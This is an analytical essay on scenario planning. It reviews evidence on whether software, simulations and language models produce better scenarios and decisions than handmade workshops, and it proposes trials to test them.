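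Forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, show how unstable long-range estimates can be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes two surveys of AI experts held a year apart. Between them, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. In the later survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. A planner who had used the median date for either milestone in a scenario tree in 2022 would soon have had to revise it.

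Sarma and colleagues still think forecasts contain useful information, but they advise using them to structure scenarios rather than as single estimates around which to optimise a plan. Defence planners prepare for a major terrorist attack even if they think it unlikely, because it would do so much harm. The RAND team also wants forecasters to answer conditional questions. "Will the rival open within six years?" is less useful to the port than "How likely is the rival to open if we announce our terminal now, and how likely if we wait?"

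A planner often doesn't need an exact probability. Suppose a full terminal earns 100 million if trade stays open and loses 60 million if it closes, while a terminal built in two stages earns 40 million if trade stays open and 10 million if it closes. The full terminal has the higher expected value as long as the probability of closed trade is below 46%. Two managers who put it at 10% and 35% can stop arguing, because the full terminal is the better choice under both estimates. If their estimates are 35% and 60%, the better choice depends on who is right, so more research into tariffs is worth paying for. A port that would go bankrupt if it lost 60 million might build in stages whatever the probability.

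### What would settle the dispute

Two questions need separate tests: whether the numbers are any good, and whether seeing them improves decisions.

To test whether probabilities improve decisions, researchers could repeat the fishery experiment with the same scenarios in every group. One group would see no probabilities, another would see experts' estimates, and a third would see a model's. Some tasks should put the robust strategy at a large disadvantage, so that people who ignore the odds do worse. Others should include a disaster missing from the scenarios, to test whether seeing probabilities makes people less ready for surprises. If the groups with probabilities did better on the first kind of task and no worse on the second, Wack's objection would be much weaker.

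Planners could test the probabilities by publishing whole trees with a probability at every fork, then scoring each fork as its date passes. The forecasts would have to beat simple baselines, such as equal odds for every branch or the rate at which similar events happened in the past. A few hundred trees from different organisations would be enough to show within two or three years whether models can estimate the probabilities of early branches. Later branches would take longer to test because they can't be scored until their dates pass.

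## Do the tools make better scenarios than a workshop?

Anyone comparing scenarios made with software to scenarios made in a workshop has to judge the scenarios themselves: whether their parts fit together, whether they could happen, how wide a range of futures the set covers, and whether it contains anything its readers had not already thought of. A scenario isn't a prediction, so planners can't score it against what happened, as they can a probability forecast once enough of the forecast dates have passed.

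The evidence so far gives some support to both software and workshops. Supporters of software expect it to produce a more consistent and broader set of scenarios, because a program checks combinations that people would skip. Supporters of workshops reply that people who know the port can tell which futures matter to it, while a program can produce a long list of consistent but irrelevant ones.

### How good are scenarios written by hand?

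In the cone-of-plausibility experiment, Dhami and colleagues assessed the scenarios about the Turkish refugee ban for completeness, relevance to the context, plausibility, coherence and transparency. These criteria overlap with the five standards planners use, but leave out whether a scenario is challenging and whether the set is varied.

The scenarios were more likely to reach high quality on coherence than on any of the other four criteria. Coherence is also the criterion closest to what consistency-checking software tests. If people are already better at making a story coherent than at making it complete or relevant, the software may be helping where they need it least. However, the finding only compares coherence with the other criteria, and a story can read coherently while going against several of the influences in a cross-impact matrix.

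The scenarios people wrote first were also more likely to be of high quality on relevance and transparency than the ones they wrote later. Whether a scenario was the baseline, the best case or the worst case made no difference. Perhaps people tire, or use their best ideas at the start. Mitchell's workshop avoids the problem by giving each quadrant of the grid to a separate team, so each team writes only one scenario.

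The related study *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique* (Önkal and Dhami, 2025) covers a method that defence and security organisations often use because people can learn it quickly and apply it alone or in groups. The subject was again migration, and the criteria were almost the same. Önkal and Dhami compared best-case, worst-case and baseline scenarios, and looked at how quality relates to the order in which the scenarios were written, the number of drivers and the warning signs that the writers chose to monitor. The number of drivers is the most relevant to software, because a program's ability to handle fifteen drivers would be less useful than it seems if scenarios with more drivers were no better.

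Neither study compared people with a program, but both show that researchers can measure the quality of handmade scenarios one criterion at a time. Comparisons with software also need to score each criterion separately, because a single overall grade would hide a gain on one and a loss on another.

### The climate panel's storylines

The most consequential handmade scenarios checked by computer are the greenhouse gas emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, published in 2000. There are four families of storylines about how the world might develop, called A1, A2, B1 and B2. The A1 family has three groups, which rely mainly on fossil fuels (A1FI), mainly on other energy sources (A1T), or on a balance of the two (A1B). A2 describes a divided world of self-reliant regions with slow, uneven income growth and a rising population. B1 describes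 a world whose regions become more alike.

Six computer models turned the storylines into 40 emissions scenarios. The IPCC's *Working Group III* report picked six of these scenarios to illustrate the whole set, all to be considered "equally sound". The models calculated the energy and emissions figures, but people had chosen by intuition which social and economic developments went together.

Vanessa Schweizer analysed those choices using cross-impact balances for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, finished in 2010. *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* summarises the results. The more consistent storylines described developments that reinforce one another and could last, while the less consistent ones described unstable combinations that the world might pass through temporarily. Schweizer concluded that the storylines were not equally plausible as descriptions of long-term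 trends.

The check also found futures that the panel had neglected. Some highly carbon-intensive combinations were fully consistent, and their emissions might exceed anything in the published set. A reader who trusted the panel's range could have underestimated how high emissions might go.

One of the two main findings depends much more than the other on Schweizer's own scores. The high-carbon futures stayed consistent when Schweizer changed the judgements in the matrix. But the A1T scenarios, which have the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, became substantially more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the influence of global environmental policy on clean energy. Somebody who believed in strong climate policy could therefore have used the same software to defend A1T. Schweizer recommended making energy and emissions policy explicit drivers, which would at least make that disagreement visible.

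It is also questionable whether "inconsistent" scenarios are less plausible, because the test favours stability and a world moving away from fossil fuels is bound to be unstable for a time. Schweizer describes some storylines as transitions, which allows for this.

Schweizer points out that, at the time of the work, global emissions had been tracking the highest rates the panel had considered. That made the neglected futures look relevant, but a few years of emissions can't confirm a century-long scenario.

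Schweizer and Kriegler published a version of the analysis in 2012. In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) responded that the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios, and even more useful when combined with techniques that ensure variety. Those techniques matter because a program that ranks futures only by consistency can return near-duplicates. In a few later comparisons, cross-impact balances again found futures that handmade sets had missed, though an unknown number of less favorable comparisons may have gone unpublished.

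People can also widen the range without software. In the same doctorate, Schweizer estimated upper and lower limits for American electricity demand in 2050 by writing down reasons why it might be very high or very low. The high case assumed hot summers, water shortages and a rapid switch from fossil fuels to electricity. Plug-in hybrid cars alone would add about 40% to a simple projection of past trends, extra air conditioning about 10% and heat pumps about 8%. In the low case, the climate stayed mild and better efficiency avoided about 40% of the expected demand. The resulting range was much wider than the one in the American government's own energy projections, and any workshop could use the same method. Some of the breadth that people credit to cross-impact software may also come from looking for reasons to doubt the expected future.

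### Agents and people listing risks

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*. They asked language models and people to list the harms that four uses of AI might cause to society at large: a chatbot companion, a talking toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that connects people considering assisted dying with providers.

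Both used the Futures Wheel. The participant writes the subject in the centre and asks what would happen next, then asks the same about each answer. In a third round, the participant looks for effects on society as a whole. The machine version had six simulated participants, or "agents", all run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Each had a one- or two-word attitude, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90% of the final consequences were harmful. Once the agents had finished, the program discarded the beneficial consequences and removed duplicates.

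Forty-two experts and 42 laypeople each filled in the same kind of wheel on a screen, working alone. Eighteen people in each group could ask an AI system for suggestions. The table gives the ranges across the AI uses and participant groups.

| | Agents | People without AI | People with AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct risks for each use | 27–47 | 7–20 | 13–33 |
| Share that experts judged systemic | 84–100% | 12–50%, apart from one list of seven that scored 100% | 24–63% |

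"Systemic" here means able to cause wide, spreading harm to society. Experts also rated the agents' risks as more novel, with average scores between 2.6 and 3.0 out of 5, while the risks people proposed mostly scored between 1 and 2.3 for novelty and originality. Even the agents' scores were no higher than the middle of the scale, so the experts did not find the lists especially surprising. The experts judged the human risks more likely and more severe.

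These results favour software on breadth, but several features of the study exaggerate the gap. One panel of 170 experts rated the agents' risks and a different panel of 120 rated the human ones, so differences between the panels may explain part of the gap. Only seven senior specialists ("domain leaders" in the study) rated both. They judged about 75% of the agents' risks systemic, compared with 93% for the 170 experts. They also disagreed with one another, with figures for the griefbot ranging from 53% to 78%.

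The agents' instructions also steered them toward what the raters were scoring. The last round's instructions included a definition of systemic consequences adapted from the European Union's rules on AI, and the raters' cards also defined systemic risk. The raters did not know who had written each answer, but the styles were easy to tell apart. Agents wrote about "market volatility" and "regulatory fragmentation", while one layperson wrote that people could die. An expert who expects a systemic risk to sound like a policy report would give the layperson's answer a lower score.

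The leaders' objections are more informative than the percentages. The leaders dismissed some of the agents' risks as too general, such as data breaches, which can happen with any AI system. They thought others had no believable cause, and one leader doubted that griefbots could make social cohesion collapse. They found some so vague that they could mean almost anything. A scenario planner would call these failures of relevance and plausibility, and counting distinct risks cannot reveal them.

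The leaders then added 19 risks that the agents had missed. For example, a child might tell the toy about abuse and the warning might never reach a school or the police, children might grieve when a company discontinues a toy, and the assisted-dying app might create a grey market in drugs. Leaders also mentioned electronic waste, one of the environmental effects that Fröhling and colleagues had found almost absent in their early trials, whichever model they used. Still, the leaders described the agents' list as broad and said it spared them from starting with a blank page.

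A more capable model might not close these gaps just by writing more. In the trials, GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences than GPT-4.1 mini, but a longer list can still omit the child who reports abuse. It is also unclear how the agents would have compared with a real workshop, because the people in the study worked alone and couldn't question one another's weak ideas or build on good ones. Both the people and the agents produced one-line risks rather than scenarios with a sequence of events.

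### Could experts tell the difference?

An earlier test used whole scenarios, although each was only a sentence long. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, Kozachek (2023) collected 1,080 human-made scenarios about Europe between 2030 and 2050 from the reports of public institutions. She had each model generate the same number. Then 42 experts in foresight, AI and language technology judged a random sample without knowing the sources.

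The experts mostly guessed wrong. On average, a human sentence received about 11 votes for "human" and 21 for "machine", while a GPT-4 sentence received about 19 for "human". Kozachek concludes that experts can't tell the two apart. But random guessing would have given both kinds similar votes, so the experts seem to have noticed a difference and misread it, perhaps taking smooth writing as a sign of a human author. Kozachek's preparation of the human sentences included a summarising step, which may have made them sound more mechanical than the original reports.

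Sentences can pass as human without being good, and those from the same models barely changed from one decade to the next. When asked about ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050, GPT-3.5 returned an identical sentence about hydrogen each time, and GPT-4 returned three variations on it. The human sentences also used 4,002 different words, compared with 2,261 for GPT-4. They were slightly longer, but that explains only part of the difference. These models are now obsolete, so the test is weak evidence about current ones. It still shows that experts can mistake repetitive model output for human work when they see the sentences one at a time.

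More recent studies don't always compare the tools with people working by hand. Coppoletta, Bechthold and Filice (2026) divided 18 master's students in Bavaria into six teams, which worked on the same case using three AI tools. The students drew on their training in foresight to judge how useful each tool was. This design can help a planner choose between tools. But it lacks a team working by hand and judges who don't know how each scenario was made, so it can't show that any of the tools improves the scenarios.

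### Why scenarios are hard to score

Differences in writing quality make it harder to compare a language model's scenarios with a workshop's. The model's prose is polished, while a workshop team may have written its draft in a hurry, so a judge who prefers the model's scenario may be responding to the prose. Researchers could have one editor rewrite every scenario to the same length and style. That would make the comparison of content fairer, but it would also remove a real advantage, because managers are more likely to remember a well-written scenario. Judges should therefore score the writing separately from the content.

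Breadth causes a different problem because it is much easier to count than relevance. Suppose a program gives the port 40 futures and a workshop gives it eight. If the port would build the same terminal in 36 of the 40, the program has found only four futures that could change the decision, while the workshop might have found five. Counting only the futures that would change the plan takes more work, because someone has to think through the plan in each one, but it measures something planners care about.

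Plausibility is even harder to test, because a future that doesn't happen may still have been plausible. Looking back at past events helps only a little, as the tests on wars and shipping routes showed, so researchers ask people for their opinion. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios*, notes that many people assume plausibility makes scenarios effective, although they know little about it.

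People also tend to rate familiar scenarios as more plausible. In the comparison by Fröhling and colleagues, the risks people came up with scored higher for likelihood and lower for novelty, and the same trade-off would appear with scenarios. Shell's managers in 1972 would probably have rated an embargo as implausible. If a panel averaged plausibility and surprise into one grade, a dull scenario could score the same as the one the company most needed.

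Some qualities of a scenario can be judged without guessing the future. Kosow proposes comparing scenarios by their consistency and their traceability, meaning whether an outsider can follow how the writers arrived at them. Traceability is a fair test of both tools and workshops, though formal methods have a natural advantage. A cross-impact matrix records every judgement behind a scenario, while a workshop may leave only photographs of sticky notes. But a traceable scenario can still be irrelevant or rest on bad assumptions.

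In a fair trial, many teams would get the same question, sources and working hours, and half of them would use the software. The same judges would then score each team's set of scenarios without knowing which teams had used it. They should see whole sets, because repetition doesn't show in a single scenario. They should also include managers who have to make the decision, since only they can say whether a scenario challenges what they believe. The number of teams matters more than the number of scenarios, because four scenarios from one workshop share the same participants, facilitator and mood, and so amount to little more than one result.

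### Which standards have the tools improved?

Each kind of tool enforces the standard its designers cared about most, but the comparisons support only a few claims that a tool's scenarios meet that standard better than handmade ones do.

| Tool | Gains over handmade work | Standards still to test against handmade work |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-impact balances | More consistent, by the method's own scores; added high-carbon futures to the climate set | Plausible, relevant, challenging |
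| Simulation with scenario discovery | Not part of these comparisons; ties each scenario to a plan's failure by design | All five |
| Search for event chains | Not part of these comparisons; Polyscene applies its own version of all five as rules | All five |
| Language models | Longer lists of risks, with higher scores for novelty | All five, for full scenarios |

The gain in variety that language models bring to lists may not extend to stories, because their drafts tend to be alike. Humans had an edge only in plausibility, and only if higher likelihood ratings are a sign of it, which planners would deny.

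Simulation can test relevance without judges. The port could check how well its workshop's grid picks out the 200 runs in which the terminal fails. If "trade closed" means growth below 1% a year, the two closed-trade scenarios cover 184 of the failures, or 92%, but more than half of the runs they cover are harmless. The computer's box had lower coverage, at 75%, but higher density, at 83%. On these invented figures, the workshop's grid misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms. The same check on real plans would show how often workshops pick the drivers that matter, at least for dangers that the simulation includes.

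## Do planners decide better with these tools?

Scenarios are worth the effort only if planners make better decisions with them than they would without them. To find out, researchers can ask participants to rate their own decisions, have independent judges score the decisions, or check what happened afterwards. Participants' ratings are the easiest to collect but the least informative, because someone who has just spent a day in a workshop has a reason to think it was worthwhile.

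### Handmade scenarios and confidence

Researchers know little about how handmade scenarios affect decisions, which is the baseline for measuring any gain from software. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) reports that there are 23 distinct approaches to creating scenarios and that few have been tested for effectiveness. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports a literature search that found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all of which used students.

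Two of the experiments measured confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares as ranges. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which meant they had become less confident. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts spanning five decades, on subjects such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who used scenarios were more confident than a control group. Schoemaker's experiment had no control group, and the MBA students probably knew more about their subjects than the undergraduates did about theirs. Either difference could explain the conflict.

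Both results are believable because a scenario can remind people of ways their forecast could fail, but its details can also make one future feel real. Schoemaker suggested that the wider ranges came from the conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes a story seem more likely. If so, scenarios would be correcting one bias with another. In a reply to critics, Derbyshire and colleagues say that their controlled experiment counts against this explanation, though they don't think one experiment can settle it.

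The third experiment, by Meissner and Wulf in 2013, found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. The students also rated their decisions as better, but nobody checked whether they were.

### Experts choosing roads and ports

Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that were deciding what to build over the next 30 years. The agencies invited shippers, carriers, planners and other experts, and told them that their advice would inform the plans. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, while keeping a similar mix of occupations in each group.

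In the morning, each group discussed its own scenario. The experts then voted with poker chips. Each expert divided 100 points among the proposed investments according to how useful they would be in that future, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. In the afternoon, everyone watched videos of all the scenarios and compared the groups' votes. The experts answered the same questionnaire before the workshop and at the end. For the first two workshops, the researchers also analysed answers from the end of the morning session.

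The scenarios changed many opinions but had no clear effect on overall confidence. At an ocean port, experts judged 15 investments before and after using the scenarios, giving 285 pairs of judgements. About 70% of the judgements changed, yet average confidence stayed at 81%. At a state transport department, 55% of 343 judgements changed, again without a clear shift in confidence. A day with scenarios therefore doesn't seem to reliably reduce overconfidence.

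The morning session influenced how the experts at the port changed their minds. When they changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% across all investments. For investments that the group had found wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. This result is partly circular, because the same experts cast the votes that defined "useful" and "wasteful". Still, the experts were assigned their scenario by lot and it affected what they recommended, which is a reason for caution about workshops that end with a single scenario, as Mitchell's ten-hour version does.

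People who were already certain were the least likely to change their minds. In both workshops, only about 36% of the most confident judgements changed after the morning session, compared with roughly three-quarters of the rest. This is partly because someone who already supports a project with complete certainty can't become more favourable. But a port most needs its scenarios to influence people like the director who is certain that trade will keep growing.

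The third workshop, at a federal agency, produced the most practical result. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting aside money for that type (the most flexible). The share of choices for specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. At the invented port, this would be like moving from one large terminal to one built in stages.

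This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 351 choices came from only 27 people, but the significance test treated them all as independent. The questionnaire also described how flexible each strategy was, which may have influenced the choices. The study had no control group because the agencies wanted everyone's advice, so a day of discussing infrastructure without scenarios might have had the same effect. The fishery experiment in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* did have a comparison group, and its results were broadly similar.

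A flexible choice is not always better. A terminal built in stages, for example, earns less in a boom than one built all at once. Phadnis and colleagues recorded the experts' recommendations but did not measure whether they were good. They also tested only a single use of scenarios, by people who would not be accountable for the result, and they don't know how long the effect lasts.

### Can planners use a computer's scenarios?

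Planners may not understand what a scenario discovery algorithm has found, a difficulty they rarely have with handmade scenarios. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, using two behavioural experiments and structured interviews with decision-makers.

The experiments concerned a way of handling the diagonal boundaries that plain boxes fit badly. An algorithm can rotate the space of drivers, which means replacing the original drivers with weighted combinations of them, and then draw the box along the new axes. Suppose the port's terminal fails whenever

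interest rate (%) + 0.1 × construction cost overrun (%) > 8

The port can survive an overrun of 30% at an interest rate of 5%, but only 10% at a rate of 7%. A single limit on the combined quantity describes this diagonal line exactly.

People preferred the scenarios from rotated drivers because these scenarios were simpler and more accurate, but mainly when the combined drivers were similar in concept. Interest rates and cost overruns both make the terminal more expensive, so a planner could call the combination "the cost of building" and write a story about it. A combination of interest rates and the rival's opening date might separate failures from successes just as well, but it would be hard to name or explain. An analyst should therefore group related drivers first and rotate only within each group, even if that makes the scenarios somewhat less accurate.

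In the interviews, experts found scenarios chosen by qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for working out what a problem included. They thought scenarios from simulations contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing between options. This suggests using a workshop first and a simulation later. But Parker and colleagues measured preferences and perceived usefulness, and people can prefer a scenario that leads them to a worse decision.

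### A workshop with AI and one without

*Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) compared four-hour scenario workshops held with 32 managers from three Taiwanese firms. Ten managers at one firm used whiteboards and sticky notes. The 22 managers at the other two firms used an assistant built on Google's Gemini, which structured the brainstorming, wrote scenario narratives and prompted the managers to analyse them.

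Managers who used AI rated their workshop's efficiency at 4.4 on average, compared with 3.4 for those who did not. They also rated the quality of the insights higher, at 4.3 against 3.8. The two AI workshops produced an average of 25.5 distinct drivers and 12.5 strategic options, compared with 14 and 7 in the one traditional workshop. With so few workshops to compare, these differences in drivers and options were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. All three workshops ended with three scenarios.

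Before and after the workshop, Wu also surveyed the managers about how they make decisions. Both groups moved towards relying on intuition and on other people's advice, and away from avoiding decisions or making them on impulse. Their scores for rational decision-making fell, but by much less with AI (from 3.79 to 3.51) than without it (from 3.82 to 2.89). Wu considers the result with AI more balanced. The scores are self-reported, though, and a four-hour workshop may have changed how the managers wanted to describe themselves more than how they decide.

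The managers also rated the quality of their strategic decisions, and Wu reports no other measure of decision quality. AI appeared to help most where managers said their firm was good both at running its existing business and at exploring new ones, which is known as ambidexterity. AI's benefit did not differ significantly with how innovative managers rated their firm. These findings are fragile because either all the managers in a firm used AI or none did. If the firm with the sticky notes had a weaker facilitator or a harder strategic problem, its managers would have given lower ratings for reasons unrelated to AI.

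### Choosing the better startup

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* describes an experiment that compared people's choices with a real outcome. Its 348 participants, recruited online, had all held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. They watched videos from two startups asking for money on Kickstarter, one for a water bottle with a filter and the other for a charging and storage product for power sockets. Participants listed the pros and cons of each, weighted them by importance, and picked the startup they expected to do better. The researchers already knew that the bottle startup had raised the money it asked for, delivered to customers on time and started selling the bottle elsewhere, and that the other startup had done none of these.

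The researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and with or without a three-minute limit per startup. The chatbot had transcripts of the videos and was told to use only those.

| | No limit, no AI | No limit, AI | Limit, no AI | Limit, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 87 | 85 | 105 | 71 |
| Kinds of reason listed, both startups together | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
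| Reasons of each kind | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reasons unrelated to customers | 17% | 42% | 13% | 30% |
| Chose the startup that succeeded | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

With AI, people considered more aspects of the problem, but in less depth. They paid more attention to costs, competitors and funding, which people otherwise tend to overlook in favour of what customers would like. But they did not pick the successful startup significantly more often.

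The broader lists may exaggerate how much participants' thinking changed, because they could include items the chatbot wrote, which participants remembered less well than their own. A planner who pastes in a chatbot's considerations without weighing them has no better basis for choosing. Participants with AI also felt more overloaded and pressed for time, and felt less ownership of their lists. Staff at Siemens had a similar complaint about their wider search for trends.

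The experiment found no significant improvement, but it could have missed a real one. Under the time limit, the AI group did 10.5 percentage points better, and with groups of this size the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 25. The bigger limitation is that everyone judged the same pair of startups, so a participant who chose correctly just because they liked water bottles would have scored as having foresight. The experiment also tested a chatbot that lists pros and cons, whereas the researchers in the Kickstarter tournament asked a model for its own forecast.

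A second experiment with a real outcome was less encouraging. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, then revise their forecasts after either consulting ChatGPT or talking to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. This supports the view that discussion helps in a way a chatbot doesn't, but the result again depends on a single case, and the more optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate if Nvidia's shares had risen far enough.

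### How much AI is too much?

Cristofaro, Augier and Leoni (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence for managerial foresight*, asked whether AI helps people think about the future or does the thinking for them. In September 2023 they gave 252 professionals in Italy up to 90 minutes to propose new versions of a vacuum cleaner made by a young company. Three experts scored each idea from 3 to 9 for its business potential, originality and feasibility, and their scores agreed well. Nobody built the products to see whether they would sell, so the results rest on the experts' judgment.

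The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups of 63. One group went straight to the product. The others first imagined the company's next ten years, including its resources and changes in technology, the economy and politics. One of these three groups did this without AI, one exchanged 5 to 15 messages with ChatGPT, and one had to exchange at least 16.

| Group | Average score for ideas |
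|---|---|
| No thinking about the future, no AI | 5.10 |
| Thinking about the future, no AI | 6.25 |
| Thinking about the future, moderate AI use | 7.20 |
| Thinking about the future, heavy AI use | 5.35 |

Thinking about the next decade improved the ideas, moderate use of ChatGPT improved them further, and heavy use removed most of the gain. The first result is encouraging for scenario planners because it came from a short exercise that needs no software.

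Cristofaro and colleagues attribute the pattern to mental effort, which they measured by the time people spent on the task. The groups that thought about the future averaged 34 minutes without AI, 61 with moderate use and 45 with heavy use. Some heavy users said they felt flooded with information, while some people without AI said they clung to their first ideas. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the differences between the groups' scores. Time is a rough measure of effort, since writing messages and reading replies takes time even for someone who isn't thinking hard. The statistics are also doubtful, because the reported effect of 0.81, with a standard error of 0.28, would normally have a p-value of about 0.004, but the paper gives 0.045.

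The limit of 15 messages should not become a rule. It came from a pilot test with 18 people, mostly doctoral students, and the heavy users had to reach a quota even if they had nothing left to ask. Today's models can also do far more per request than ChatGPT could in 2023, so the number of messages is a poor guide to how much someone relies on them. The more lasting lesson is that people should form their own view of the future, use AI to challenge it, and stop before its suggestions replace their own ideas.

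Everyone in this experiment and the startup experiment worked alone, so the results could differ in a workshop. Colleagues might notice a weak AI suggestion that one person would accept. AI might also help groups with what Parker, in the talk reported by Maven's Notebook, calls "production blocking", in which people discussing one another's ideas come up with fewer than they would have separately.

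### Why so few studies measure real outcomes

Scenario planners make decisions whose results take decades to appear. An agency that chose a rail line after one of Phadnis and colleagues' workshops could not judge the choice over its full 30 years until the 2040s. By then, recessions, new laws and changes of management would have affected the result as much as the original decision.

Even when results arrive quickly, luck makes it hard to judge whether a tool helped. A port that plans carelessly can still prosper if trade booms just after it builds a huge terminal, and an earthquake can ruin a port that plans carefully. Researchers therefore need many decisions to tell skill from luck. If a tool raised the chance that a decision turns out well from 50% to 60%, a very valuable gain, they would need about 390 organisations with the tool and 390 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the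 difference. Parker points out that few people make decisions of this kind, that their time is expensive, and that their tasks are hard to reproduce in an experiment.

Comparing companies that already use scenarios with companies that don't would be cheaper but misleading. Phadnis and colleagues describe a 2001 study that found companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but this may be because successful companies can more easily afford planners. Many companies also keep their planning methods private, so researchers can't easily compare performance before and after a company adopts scenarios.

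Some scholars doubt that experiments can help at all. In 1977 the management researcher Henry Mintzberg argued that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how organisations behave. Derbyshire and colleagues agree that the world is complex, but they think imperfect experiments can still add to the evidence alongside case studies, even though no single study will be decisive. They acknowledge that the more an experiment allows for differences between organisations, the more participants it needs and the harder it is to carry out.

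### A trial that would measure them

Researchers could reduce the effect of luck by scoring each decision in many futures instead of one. They could ask 90 teams of managers to plan a simulated port's investments over 15 years. A third of the teams would write scenarios by hand, a third would use software, and a third would spend the same number of hours with an ordinary forecast. Each team would submit a plan with rules for changing course, such as "build the second half if traffic passes this level". The researchers would run every plan through the same 1,000 futures and compare the average results, the worst results and the number of failures.

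The futures would have to come from a model that the teams had not seen and the software did not use, and some should include events that the software leaves out. Otherwise a team using simulation could tailor its plan to the futures it would be tested on. This trial could be finished within a year. It would show whether the tools lead to better plans, but not whether a real organisation would carry them out.

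For that, researchers need organisations that face similar decisions often and see the results soon. Water utilities are one possibility, because they prepare for droughts, floods and breakdowns every year. If 300 utilities agreed to take part, the researchers would assign 100 to handmade scenarios, 100 to scenarios made with software and 100 to their usual planning. The last group would receive the software after five years, so it could serve as the control group that Phadnis and colleagues lacked without being permanently denied the tool. The assignment should be random within each region, because one drought can affect many neighbouring utilities.

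Before the trial, the researchers would publish the outcomes they planned to compare, such as days of water restrictions, emergency spending and money lost on abandoned projects. With 100 utilities in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but could easily miss a smaller one. They should also record when each utility first responded to a developing drought, because a faster response could show up within a year or two, long before anyone could tell whether a new reservoir had been a good investment.
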